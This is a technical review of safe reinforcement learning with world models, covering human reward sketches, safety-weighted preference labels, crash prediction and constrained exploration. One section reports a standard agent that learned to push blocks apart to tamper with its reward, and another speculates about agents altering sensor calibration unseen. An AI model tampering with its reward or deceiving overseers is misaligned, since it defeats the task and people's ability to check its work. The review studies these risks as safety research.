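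The type of feedback mattered a great deal. With the original ReQueST labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of "good". A sketch is informative even when the agent never reaches the apple, because the curve rises as the agent gets closer. The number of sketches mattered less, as performance stopped improving after roughly 250.

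The result is less impressive than the violation counts suggest because planning was slow and took a lot of computing power. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, or about sixty times as long as the episode itself. That delay is workable in a simulation, which can be paused until the next plan is ready, but not in a moving car.

The other limit is that Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world application. Ideally, a developer would test the agent inside the world model before deployment, but the world model's predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode. The reward model's error on held-out sketches was also a poor predictor of how well the agent would behave.

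### Why the blocks test tampering

In the dangerous-blocks arena, the distance between the two red blocks determines a standard agent's reward. When they are about one metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of 1, the environment moves one block another metre away. An agent that bumps into a block therefore changes its own reward. If it moves the block that the environment uses for signalling, the environment corrects the position at the next step, but if it moves the other block, the reward stays wrong until the episode ends.

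This is a small model of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. A robot could do something similar if it could reach the computer that stores its score. Tampering is particularly difficult to unlearn by trial and error. An agent that falls off a cliff receives a penalty afterwards, but an agent that pushes the blocks apart receives a high reward, so it learns to do it again. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart. Its reward then stayed at the maximum regardless of the apples, and it barely performed the task.

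Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task in these arenas. Its reward came from the sketches, which assign −10 to getting close to a block, so it had no incentive to move the blocks. It still touched them more often than it fell off the edge in the other variant, because the blocks are hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

The comparison was uneven, since only the standard agent depended on a reward it could corrupt. The experiment shows that human judgements of imagined behaviour can replace a vulnerable reward signal. It did not test whether people can discover tampering, because the contractors had instructions to penalise contact with red blocks and did not need to know what the blocks were for. Rahtz and colleagues also had to choose starting positions from which the agent could see the blocks, because the world model generated blocks in arbitrary places when the first frame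 did not show them.

### Comparisons without a person

In MoP-RL, Liu and colleagues replace such frame-by-frame judgements with choices between two trajectories from the planner. In each round, the planner samples many action sequences, imagines where each one leads, keeps those with the highest predicted reward and samples similar ones for the next round. MoP-RL saves trajectories from every round because those from the last round alone might be too similar for a person to compare.

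In a simple maze, MoP-RL reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs and 60 comparisons. PEBBLE, a model-free method that also learns from comparisons, needed 200 training runs. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its world model, and PEBBLE had used 150 to prepare, which brings the totals to 1,030 and 350. MoP-RL therefore uses fewer runs overall only if several users share its world model.

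The world model helped more when the agent had to work from images of the maze. After 2,800 runs, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of test runs, or 69% when it also had ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300 runs.

These results provide little evidence about how the method would work with real people, because every answer came from a program that never made a mistake and skipped pairs that were too close to call. They also provide little evidence about safety. MoP-RL keeps acting in the real environment while it learns the reward, and its planner adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, so a wrong reward model could cause real violations before the person has corrected it. ReQueST, by contrast, doesn't deploy the agent until the person is satisfied. Liu and colleagues leave user studies and safety-critical tasks to future work.

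### Crashing on purpose

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested comparisons with real users. In their method, DROPJ, a person makes ten short drives inside the world model. These drives take five minutes in total and replaced about 242 minutes of waiting for ReQueST's queries. The person also causes accidents on purpose, so that the reward model has examples of them.

The program cuts the drives into short clips and shows the person two at a time. It asks whether each clip is safe, and only if both are does it ask which one is better. The answers therefore also reveal whether safety was the reason for the preference, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call a justification. Each pair receives a label μ:

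| First clip | Second clip | Better clip | Label μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | First (automatic) | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Second (automatic) | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Neither (automatic) | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

Safety thus has a weight of 1, and any other reason, such as faster driving, has a weight of 0.75. The reward model learns by minimising

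loss = −[ μ ln p + (1 − μ) ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the probability that the person prefers the first clip, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.75. That happens when the first clip's total reward is about 1.1 higher than the second's. For a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The reward model therefore learns a modest advantage for a fast lap over a slow one, while the gap between staying on the road and leaving it can keep growing until training stops or other answers pull against it.

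Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that such a reward model prioritises safety. The proof relies on the size of the correction from each answer during training, which is the difference between p and μ. When the reward model is undecided (p = 0.5), the difference is 0.5 for a safety answer and 0.25 for an ordinary one, so the correction from the safety answer is twice as large. This explains why the agent should favour safety, but it does not set an upper limit on the number of violations. The outcome also depends on how many pairs of each kind the person judges.

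The experiment showed a clear gain in safety. After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the DROPJ car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road. It spent significantly less time on the grass than a car that had learned from plain preferences (p = 0.0036). Its return, the total reward over a drive, was significantly lower than with plain preferences when ties were allowed (p = 0.0058), but not when they weren't (p = 0.16). The standard agent, which spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass, reached an average return of around 2,800.

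The p-values are based on ten test drives using the best model from each method, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the experimenters repeated the training. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as completely safe, but they do not count the recordings for the world model, which included some deliberately unsafe driving.

Evidence from robotics supports showing accidents to the reward model. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three robot reward models, which learn mostly from successful behaviour, with human judgements of real robot videos. When robots picked up and placed objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of video pairs in the same order as people did. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl that the robot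 was supposed to avoid, and all three models still gave the robot a high reward.

Tian and colleagues found that one of these models agreed better with people after it was given videos of real failures. They are more doubtful about artificial failures. Another of the three models was trained on "failures" that its designers made by altering recordings of successes, and these do not faithfully reproduce how robots fail in use. A person who crashes inside a world model produces a more natural sequence of actions, but the consequences are still the model's predictions.

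### How many mistakes can the person make?

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing some of the answers. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, DROPJ still avoided the grass almost completely, while the performance of plain preferences dropped markedly. DROPJ was much more sensitive to errors in safety-critical pairs, where at least one car entered an unsafe state. It was somewhat robust when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but its performance collapsed above 15%.

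Both results follow from the labels. A wrong answer about two safe clips can move the label from 0.75 to 0.25 at most, but a wrong answer about safety can move it from 1 to 0. Safety answers therefore carry more weight, whether they are correct or not.

Real people made fewer such mistakes, although the evidence comes from only two of them. One person provided the original answers, and a second judged all 600 Car Racing pairs again. Among the pairs that both answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 safety-critical pairs (about 2%) and 22 of 97 others (about 23%). An agent that learned from the second person's answers also stayed off the grass in its test drives, with an average return of 2,086.

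The 2% figure excludes pairs that either person skipped. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, and only one of them skipped another 38, so at least one person skipped 35% of the pairs. The usual reasons were visual errors in the imagined scenes and borderline cases, such as a car that veers slightly towards the grass but quickly corrects. Skipping keeps unreliable answers out of the training data, but it also leaves the reward model with fewer judgments to learn from about the edge of the road, which a real car will also reach.

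Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of reward models could flag answers that differ from its predictions for the person to check. In a preliminary test, this easily caught clear oversights. But the ensemble has to start from error-free answers, and it could repeat any misconception in them.

### More than one kind of danger

Obstacle Car Racing adds potholes and other cars to the track. The person now names the most serious reason for rejecting a clip, and each reason has its own weight. This harder task required 60 imagined drives instead of 10 and 1,500 comparisons instead of 500.

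With potholes but no other cars, the scheme worked much as before. The agent hit fewer potholes and touched the grass less when both dangers had a weight of 1 and ordinary preferences had 0.75 than when all three weights were 1. With the weight for potholes lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but drove over more potholes. Lowering the weight for grass instead made the car swerve onto the grass to keep its distance from potholes.

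Once other cars were on the track, giving safety extra weight no longer clearly helped. The agent hit fewer cars but touched the grass and the potholes more often. When the experimenters slightly reduced the weight for collisions, the agent hit more potholes as well, because collisions often pushed it into them. When they reduced the weight for grass to 0.98, the agent hit no cars and very few potholes in the tests, but it left the road more often.

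A developer can therefore use the weights to decide which accidents matter most, but has to find suitable values by experiment. Kazantzidis and colleagues did this by testing the finished agents in the game. With a real car, the developer would need another way to find out whether a small change in one weight increases a different kind of accident.

### Can people recognise danger in a predicted video?

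All of this assumes that a person can tell from a predicted video whether the behaviour is dangerous. The videos that Rahtz and colleagues used were often hard to read. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a reward of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. But 0 was also the value for a harmless view of a wall, so the reward model would have learned to treat an unreadable fall as harmless. DROPJ avoids this problem by letting people skip a clip.

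Newer video generators produce sharper images, but their physics is still unreliable. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five generators the first frame and a description of real videos that showed clear physical processes, such as pouring or cutting. People could identify at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. Even untrained viewers readily noticed such errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the AI models tested as judges, missed them in 74.4% of the faulty third-person videos and 90.1% of the faulty first-person ones. This result favours keeping a person as the judge, at least over that model.

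Even so, people do not catch or explain everything. *WorldPhy* (2026), which tests the physical realism of imagined robot behaviour, notes that errors can be brief and fill only a small part of the frame. Its four annotators had robotics experience, but their scores alone did not always show what was wrong. Explaining every error would have taken them too long, so the language model GPT-6 Astra drafted the explanations and the annotators checked them.

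Even people who can tell when a video looks wrong may not know what would really happen. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) has people score the visible physics separately from whether the outcome fits a hidden property, because the two scores can differ. Suppose an imagined robot places a box on a thin shelf and the shelf holds. The video may look natural, but if the real box is full of books, the shelf will break. A person who doesn't know the weight would label the action as safe, even with a sharper image.

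Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise unsafe states in tasks of current practical interest. They are less confident about future systems, which might tamper in ways that are harmful precisely because people cannot recognise them. The red blocks were easy to see, and the contractors knew to penalise contact with them. If an agent instead changed the calibration of a sensor, an imagined video might show nothing unusual, and a careful contractor would draw the same curve as for honest work. Collecting more sketches would then repeat the mistake. The researchers say guarding against this will require progress in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose behaviour they cannot fully judge on their own. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, so that each has an incentive to point out what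 the other is hiding.

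## Can a model imagine a danger it has never seen?

A person can judge an imagined accident only if the world model can produce one. An obvious objection is that world models learn from recordings, so a model may not be able to imagine a fall until a real one has been recorded. Imagination could then reduce the number of accidents, but it couldn't prevent the first.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot has explored the first five cells of a dark corridor but has never moved from the fifth to the sixth. The sixth cell could have a floor (corridor A) or be a drop (corridor B). The two corridors are otherwise identical, and the robot can't sense any difference between them from the first five cells.

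Let D be the recording of everything the robot has done. Both corridors are equally likely to produce this recording, so P(D | A) = P(D | B). These two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The recording therefore doesn't change the odds of a floor. Making D longer with a million more trips through the same five cells wouldn't change them either.

A learning algorithm that receives the same data in both corridors also has to make the same prediction in both. If its model gives the floor a probability of q, the correct outcome has probability q in corridor A and 1 − q in corridor B, and these can't both be above 0.5. An ensemble doesn't help much, because its members disagree about the sixth cell equally in both corridors. The robot could refuse to enter any cell they disagree about, but then it would never get through corridor A.

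Any useful prediction about the sixth cell must therefore come from an assumption built into the model or from generalisation, which means applying what the model learned elsewhere. Not every assumption helps. For example, a model that assumed an untried action would leave the state unchanged would be wrong in both corridors. Researchers who design safe exploration methods accept this limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes ensuring safety without any prior knowledge about the system as unrealistic.

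Suppose the corridors are lit and the robot's camera shows a black patch ahead in corridor B. The recordings from the two corridors now differ, but a model with no experience of black patches can't tell whether the patch is a hole or black paint, and the same proof applies to those two possibilities. The image is useful only if the model has learned from other places what such a patch means, or if a person supplies that knowledge.

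### Learning from safe recordings only

In the apple arena, the contractors who drew the reward sketches supplied the knowledge of what was dangerous. To test whether the real falls had mattered, Rahtz and colleagues retrained the world model without the recordings that contained unsafe states. They also had contractors sketch new clips for the reward model, because the world model that generated the old clips had learned from real falls. The agent's safety did not change significantly in either the cliff-edge or the dangerous-blocks arena.

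The method doesn't need recordings of falls because the agent can see the edge before reaching it. Contractors were told to visit the edges of the arena without falling off, so careful contractors recorded the edge from close by. A world model can learn from these recordings how the view of the edge changes as the agent walks towards it. The sketches penalised getting too close, so the planner avoids a strip along the edge, and the model never has to predict what happens beyond it. In corridor B, the equivalent would be a person marking the fifth cell as unsafe. However, the agent also avoids some safe ground and misses any apples there.

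The warning also depended on the agent's camera facing the direction of travel. This was true of the deployed agent because its planner considered only sequences in which it turned and then walked forward. Contractors could also walk backwards, and Rahtz and colleagues mention walking backwards off the edge as a case that a developer might want to try by hand inside the world model. A robot that reverses with only a front camera would not get the warning.

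The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because even the full set of recordings contained little information about falling. The contractors made few mistakes, and each fall ended the episode immediately. The experiment compared a model that had a few examples of falls with one that had none, and it shows that those few examples were unnecessary in an arena where the agent can see the hazard coming.

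### Dangers that give no warning

Rahtz and colleagues concede that some dangers come without visible warning, so there are no near-unsafe states for a person to mark. Their example is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed, and once the gripper opens it is too late to save it.

They suggest that the robot drop plastic cups instead, in the hope that the world model will generalise to porcelain. This might work because the model doesn't have to predict the broken pieces. If it has learned that cups fall when the gripper opens, a person who sees an imagined porcelain cup leave the gripper can label that moment as unsafe. The substitute is less useful if the two cups behave differently before the fall. For example, a heavy, glazed cup might slip out of a grip that holds a plastic one, and recordings of plastic cups would not show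 this.

It may also be enough for the agent to learn the right behaviour well. An agent rewarded for carrying the cup with its gripper closed may rarely come close to dropping it, so it matters less whether the reward model penalises a drop. But this doesn't work when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did. Rahtz and colleagues suggested both ideas as possibilities but did not test either with cups.

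Other tasks need recordings of the risky behaviour itself. A helicopter responds differently during aerobatics than in ordinary flight, so careful exploration isn't enough to train the world model. An expert would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres, and few people can do that safely.

### Should the recordings include accidents?

Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend that the data include past failures or controlled unsafe behaviour, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers, as well as safe recordings. Such data would help their method, DROPJ, because the person deliberately drives off the road inside the world model, which must be able to depict the result. For a catastrophic hazard such as a cliff, however, they treat the states close to it as the unsafe ones, as Rahtz and colleagues did. The two groups therefore differ mainly about hazards that an agent can enter and leave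 again.

Evidence from a driving program supports including hazards in training data. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner that learned only from successful drives in the simulator CARLA. It had no examples of an imminent collision or its aftermath, so it drove on as usual in those situations. In numerous cases it kept accelerating after a crash and often hit something else. The planner chooses how to drive rather than predicting what will happen, but a world model with the same gap in its data would have equally little basis for predicting the aftermath of a crash.

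Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested how many recordings their world model needed. Its prediction error barely fell beyond 600 recordings, so they trained two weaker models on 25 and 10. They repeated the imagined drives with each model and collected new human answers. With 25 recordings, about 4% of the original number, the model could barely reproduce bends. The car still drove well, even through bends, and its return and safety declined very little. A car trained on plain preferences got clearly worse. With 10 recordings, the car could drive only in the most basic way. The version with potholes and other cars normally needed more data.

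This experiment varied the number of recordings and not the share that showed unsafe driving, so it doesn't settle whether the accidents were necessary. More relevant to unfamiliar dangers is what happened when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the track or the car after training. They describe the results in words:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Opposite driving direction | The car still drove the track successfully |
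| Wider road | No significant decline |
| Narrower road | With safety answers, the car tried to stay on the road even when it barely fitted; with plain preferences, it couldn't stay on unless someone retuned the planner |
| Very sharp bends | Mostly the same as on the narrower road, though the car with safety answers sometimes had to stop |
| Larger car | Slightly worse performance |
| New colour for either the grass or the road | Performance remained competitive |
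| New colours for both | Significantly worse performance |

The colour changes are the most revealing because they left the hazard unchanged. Kazantzidis and colleagues think that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. When they changed one colour, the reward model could still use the other, but when they changed both, it could no longer tell good plans from bad ones. An agent may therefore fail to recognise a familiar hazard that looks different. The researchers suggest adding a few new recordings and human answers, or varying the textures, lighting and colours in the original recordings. The second option requires the developer to anticipate how the agent's surroundings will change.

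### Learning from other people's accidents

Dashboard cameras have already recorded thousands of crashes, so an agent's developers don't have to cause accidents to collect data on them. A world model trained on these videos could learn what a crash looks like before the agent's own vehicle has had one. Rahtz and colleagues similarly point out that recording people doing tasks they would do anyway causes no additional accidents.

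But a model can learn about crashes from driving videos only if some of the videos show them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that the usual datasets consist almost entirely of collision-free driving. Crashes are rare, and the drivers who record the data generally brake or steer away in time. The dangerous situations that are recorded almost always end safely, so a world model learns to predict safe endings.

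The researchers tested two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes in which the car with the camera crashed. They gave each model an image from shortly before the collision and the path that the car actually took, and checked by eye whether the generated video contained a crash. Given an image from half a second before impact, Vista predicted a crash in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, either the imagined car left the path it was supposed to follow or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one of Vista's videos, a van about to be hit vanished, so an agent that planned with such a model would have no reason to brake.

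For comparison, the researchers trained a "neutral world model" on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes. During training, they also gave more weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. Half a second before impact, this model predicted the crash in 86% of the scenes. But it also falsely predicted collisions in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same accident collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset, no model had a false alarm rate above 1%.

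The crash videos may not explain the whole difference. The neutral model had trained on other clips from the collection that supplied the test scenes, so it was familiar with this kind of footage, and the extra weight on road users probably helped too. Still, the 8% figure shows that the model had not just learned to predict a crash whenever a video resembled that collection.

A second test used scenes from outside the training data. In six trials, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van that a person was driving at low speed. For selected moments in the recordings, Vista and the neutral model each predicted what would happen if the van kept going or braked, and a formula used each model's predictions to choose between the two. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the neutral model's predictions led to braking in all 30 decisions, and Vista's in only 30%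 of them. Before the crossing, Vista's predictions always led to the correct choice, while the neutral model's led to unnecessary braking in three of 30 cases, each just before the dummy started to move. The difference after the dummy began to cross is large, but there were only six trials, and neither model controlled the van.

The neutral model predicted a danger that was absent from any data about this van or this road because it had learned from thousands of crashes elsewhere. The corridor argument allows this kind of generalisation. For a new type of machine, however, there may be no such crash data to learn from.

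General video may not be an adequate substitute for crash clips. The neutral model's developers started with Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on other videos, and still added the crash clips. The experiment doesn't show how much the earlier training contributed. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2, a world model pretrained on more than a million hours of video, still required refinement on robot data. More video also won't correct the bias if nearly all of it ends safely.

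The bias is easy to miss because Vista and GEM produced convincing videos of ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues contrast learned simulators with those based on physical equations, which may have explicit conditions for validity. A learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. A developer who wants to know whether a model can predict crashes therefore has to test it on crashes.

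### Exploring outwards from safe behaviour

If no suitable recordings exist, the agent has to collect its own data without causing accidents. ActSafe does this by starting from policies that already satisfy the safety constraint, which might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It trains a world model that also estimates its own uncertainty, so that several versions of the world remain plausible. In simplified form, it then looks for the policy π that solves

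maximise E[ Σ σ(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  max over f of C(π, f) ≤ d

Here σ is the uncertainty about an action's outcome, f is any plausible version of the world, and C(π, f) is the policy's expected total cost in that version. The agent explores where it is most uncertain, but only with policies that stay under the limit d even in the worst plausible case. The new data rules out some versions of the world, so more policies meet the constraint and the agent can explore further. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent maximizes the task reward instead of uncertainty, under the same constraint.

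ActSafe's guarantee depends on similar states and actions having similar consequences. Suppose the corridor floor can fall by at most 10 cm per cell, and water covers any floor 50 cm or more below the fifth cell. The ninth cell can be at most 40 cm lower than the fifth, so the robot can safely go that far, but the tenth might be under water. If the robot finds that the ninth cell is only 5 cm lower than the fifth, the next four cells must be dry too. By repeating this process, it can explore a long corridor without entering the water.

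Corridor B breaks this assumption because its floor ends abruptly. A designer could allow for such drops by raising the limit from 10 cm to several metres per cell, but then the sixth cell would never count as safe and the robot would stay where it was. The limit is prior knowledge that the recordings can't provide. As and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, then with high probability the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode of learning.

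The first tests of ActSafe used two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The world model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. ActSafe never violated the safety constraint during ten episodes of exploration, but a version that used only the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty did. Because of its caution, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods.

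The guarantee is harder to achieve with camera images, for which As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks similar to Dreamer's world model. A network with random starting weights cannot yet predict danger, so they gave the agent 200,000 practice steps in which violations did not count. This was less than 5% of the data, which implies more than four million steps in total. In simulated navigation tasks, ActSafe then violated the constraint far less than the methods it was compared with, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. As and colleagues say the practice period represents a controlled or supervised setting, such as an empty car park for a learner driver. A real robot would need such a place, and any accidents there should count towards its total.

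## How does an agent practise avoiding accidents inside its own model?

ReQueST needs a person because nothing else in the system marks a state as unsafe. If a collision sensor or a written rule already does this, the agent can practise unsupervised. It imagines trajectories in its world model, has accidents in them, and adjusts its policy until the imagined accidents become rare. Several agents trained in this way hardly ever enter an unsafe state in their final test. But a final test doesn't show how many violations the agent had in its actual environment on the way there, and for most of these agents the number was large. (In all the experiments below, the "real" environment is itself a simulator.)

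### Seeing an accident a few steps ahead

In many tasks, looking a short way ahead is enough to prevent an accident. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about two seconds and 14 metres. If it is ten metres from a wall at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever the agent does with the brake and accelerator. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable. The engineer has to tell the agent which states are unsafe, such as touching the wall, but doesn't have to list the irrecoverable ones, which would require knowing in advance how the car behaves.

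The method assumes that an irrecoverable state always leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, H. If the car makes ten decisions per second, H is about 20. The assumption fits falls and collisions well but slow dangers badly. For example, a robot that has wandered too far to get back before its battery runs out may drive on for an hour before anything goes wrong.

Given H, the size of the penalty follows from a comparison between two extreme cases. Suppose the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max. During training, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. The best that a doomed agent can hope for is the maximum reward for H steps and then the penalty for ever:

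best doomed total = [ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

The worst that can happen to an agent that stays safe is the minimum reward for ever:

worst safe total = r_min / (1 − γ)

If the first total is smaller than the second, then even the dullest safe life beats the most profitable doomed one, and an agent that maximises its total reward will always choose a safe action. Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

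C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, C must be above about 0.11 for an H of 10, 1.7 for an H of 100, and 151 for an H of 500. The first figure can be so small because the penalty recurs at every step. In ten steps, a doomed agent can collect at most 9.56 points after discounting, and a penalty of 0.106 per step from then on cancels them out. C has to grow so quickly with H because discounting shrinks later penalties. A penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its original size.

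This removes some of the guesswork from the older penalty method, where the right penalty depended on how many points each path earned. Thomas and colleagues let the program recalculate C after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards so far. The designer still has to guess H. If H is too small, the penalty is too weak, but a larger H requires longer imagined trajectories, which give prediction errors more time to accumulate.

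The derivation also assumes that the agent can predict the consequences of its actions perfectly. Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect world model. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in the set. If some action still scores at least as high as the worst safe total, the agent's choice is safe. In situations very different from any the agent has recorded, the set has to be large, and there may be no action that passes this test.

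The agent in the experiments averages over an ensemble's predictions instead of using the worst one, because using the worst made it too cautious to explore. The proof therefore explains why the method should work but doesn't cover this agent. It also applies only if an action has the same result every time. An appendix sketches a version for environments involving chance, but there the penalty works only if a doomed action is clearly more likely to end in an accident than a safe one.

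In the experiments, the agent controlled four simulated bodies that earned reward by moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A violation meant landing on its head for the cheetah and falling over for the others. The agent first acted at random, then cycled through running real episodes, retraining the ensemble, and practising on ten-step imagined trajectories that started from recorded states. Nine tenths of the data in each policy update was imagined.

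Thomas and colleagues measured the total number of violations during training, which matters most for safe exploration. Their agent earned similar or better rewards than four model-free methods designed for safety, with far fewer violations. They report these results only as curves averaged over five runs, without totals. A version without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations, which suggests that a world model alone doesn't make an agent careful. Raising C above the calculated value further reduced violations but slowed learning.

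### A price on cost

The other approach is the constrained formulation, in which the designer sets a ceiling d on expected total cost. Training algorithms generally work by maximising a single number, so they need a way to turn the ceiling into part of that number. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

where J_R is its expected total reward and J_C its expected total cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

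λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J_C − d) )

The constant η sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls while the agent stays below it, but never drops below zero.

In the earlier example, the cliff path earns 10 points with a 10% chance of falling, the inland path earns 8 points with a 1% chance, and the ceiling is 0.05 falls per trip. Suppose η is 100 and the penalty per fall starts at 0. The agent takes the cliff path and exceeds the ceiling by 0.05, so the penalty rises by 5. After five such rounds the penalty is 25. The inland path scores higher after the penalty once it passes 22.2, so the agent moves inland. There it is 0.04 below the ceiling, so the penalty drops to 21 and the agent returns to the cliff.

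The agent keeps switching back and forth, averaging about 0.05 falls per trip in the long run. It stays within the ceiling on average but exceeds it in some rounds. Researchers reduce these swings by adding a term that grows with the square of the amount over the ceiling, or by using the method a thermostat uses to avoid overshooting.

If each round in this example consisted of 100 real trips, the agent would fall about 50 times in 500 trips before the penalty for falling first became high enough to move it inland. With an accurate world model, the agent can run those 500 trips in imagination and arrive at the same penalty without a real fall.

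### Hopeful about reward, cautious about cost

A world model is inaccurate at first, however, so the agent has to decide how to handle its uncertainty. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) treats reward and cost in opposite ways. Its agent, LAMBDA, came before ActSafe and has the same lead researcher. LAMBDA uses a Dreamer-style world model, but instead of a single set of network weights it keeps a probability distribution over weights, estimated from how they changed during training. This takes less memory than an ensemble.

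For each policy update, LAMBDA draws several models from the distribution and simulates the same policy from the same starting state in each. It then keeps the highest estimates of reward and cost. Suppose five models predict total rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and total costs of 10, 15, 18, 20 and 30, with a cost ceiling of 25. The average cost is 18.6, so an agent that used averages would accept the policy. LAMBDA uses 30, which is above the ceiling, so it increases the penalty on cost. It also uses 12 for the reward, which steers it towards behaviour that might earn a very high reward.

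The test was SG6, a set of six tasks from Safety Gym, a standard collection of simulated navigation problems. A robot sees small images from its own camera and has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. The limit was a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The cost is generally 1 for each step in a hazard, rather than 1 for each separate violation, so one slow drive through a hazard could use up the whole allowance.

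LAMBDA was the only agent in the comparison to finish training under the ceiling in all six tasks. It used 1 to 2 million real steps, while the model-free agents had 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. LAMBDA made up for having less real experience by practising on about 12 million imagined steps for every real episode. It failed at one task, pushing the box, which As and colleagues attribute to how little the robot could see.

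They then changed one part at a time. A version that averaged over the models was less safe and less successful, so treating reward and cost in opposite ways mattered. A version that had no trained policy and instead planned each action with the same world model did considerably worse, because it couldn't account for anything beyond the end of its plan.

### Planning, practising, or both

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) fixed that weakness of planning. Like LAMBDA, it has a network that estimates the cost expected after the imagined trajectory ends. One of its several versions trains a policy on imagined 15-step trajectories with a penalty on cost, much as LAMBDA does, and then acts without planning. The others plan every action.

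Their planner refines its action sequences over several rounds, as MoP-RL's does, but it predicts cost as well as reward and also tries sequences from a policy trained only for reward. If enough sequences stay under the cost ceiling, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.

The ceiling on cost covers a whole episode, so the planner scales up the predicted cost of a short plan before comparing the two. One unsafe step in a 15-step plan becomes a cost of about 67 in an episode of 1,000 steps. With a ceiling of 25, the planner therefore rejects a plan if it predicts a single collision, even though the ceiling allows 25 unsafe steps per episode. This extra strictness only helps when the planner predicts the collision.

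After 2 million real steps on five tasks with camera images, the version that practises without planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with a 94.3% lower total penalty for safety violations. Huang and colleagues found that planning worked better when obstacles moved, probably because the agent could react to its latest predictions. Practice worked better when the best solution was an awkward manoeuvre, which in this case was wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box to push it quickly. A policy can discover such a manoeuvre over many thousands of imagined attempts, while a planner has only a moment to search for it.

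A fixed limit on a plan's predicted safety violations causes trouble early in training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) found that the agent hardly learned under a strict limit. Its policy was still clumsy, so nearly every plan exceeded the limit on predicted long-term violations. With a generous limit, violations rose steeply. Counting only the violations within each plan didn't help either, because plans were three steps long, and allowing one unsafe step in each could add up to about 70 in a 200-step episode.

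The SPOWL agent predicts what its own policy would do next and accepts a plan only if it expects the plan to earn at least as much reward as the policy does on average, with no greater a penalty for unsafe behaviour. It then compares the plan's action with the policy's and takes the plan's only if it is at least as good on both measures. In the experiments, planning supplied more than 60% of the actions. These tests become stricter as the policy improves, but if the policy is unsafe, an equally unsafe plan can pass.

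*Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each aim. One practises only to earn reward. The other practises keeping safety cost low and imitating the first, so that it does more than stand still. The imitation relies on a third network, which tries to tell from an action which policy chose it. Before each real step, the agent imagines what would happen if the reward policy carried on. If the predicted cost exceeds a limit, the cautious policy takes over, which is a form of vetoing actions at run time. This can help only if the agent looks far enough ahead, because the cautious policy has no good action left once the agent is in an irrecoverable state.

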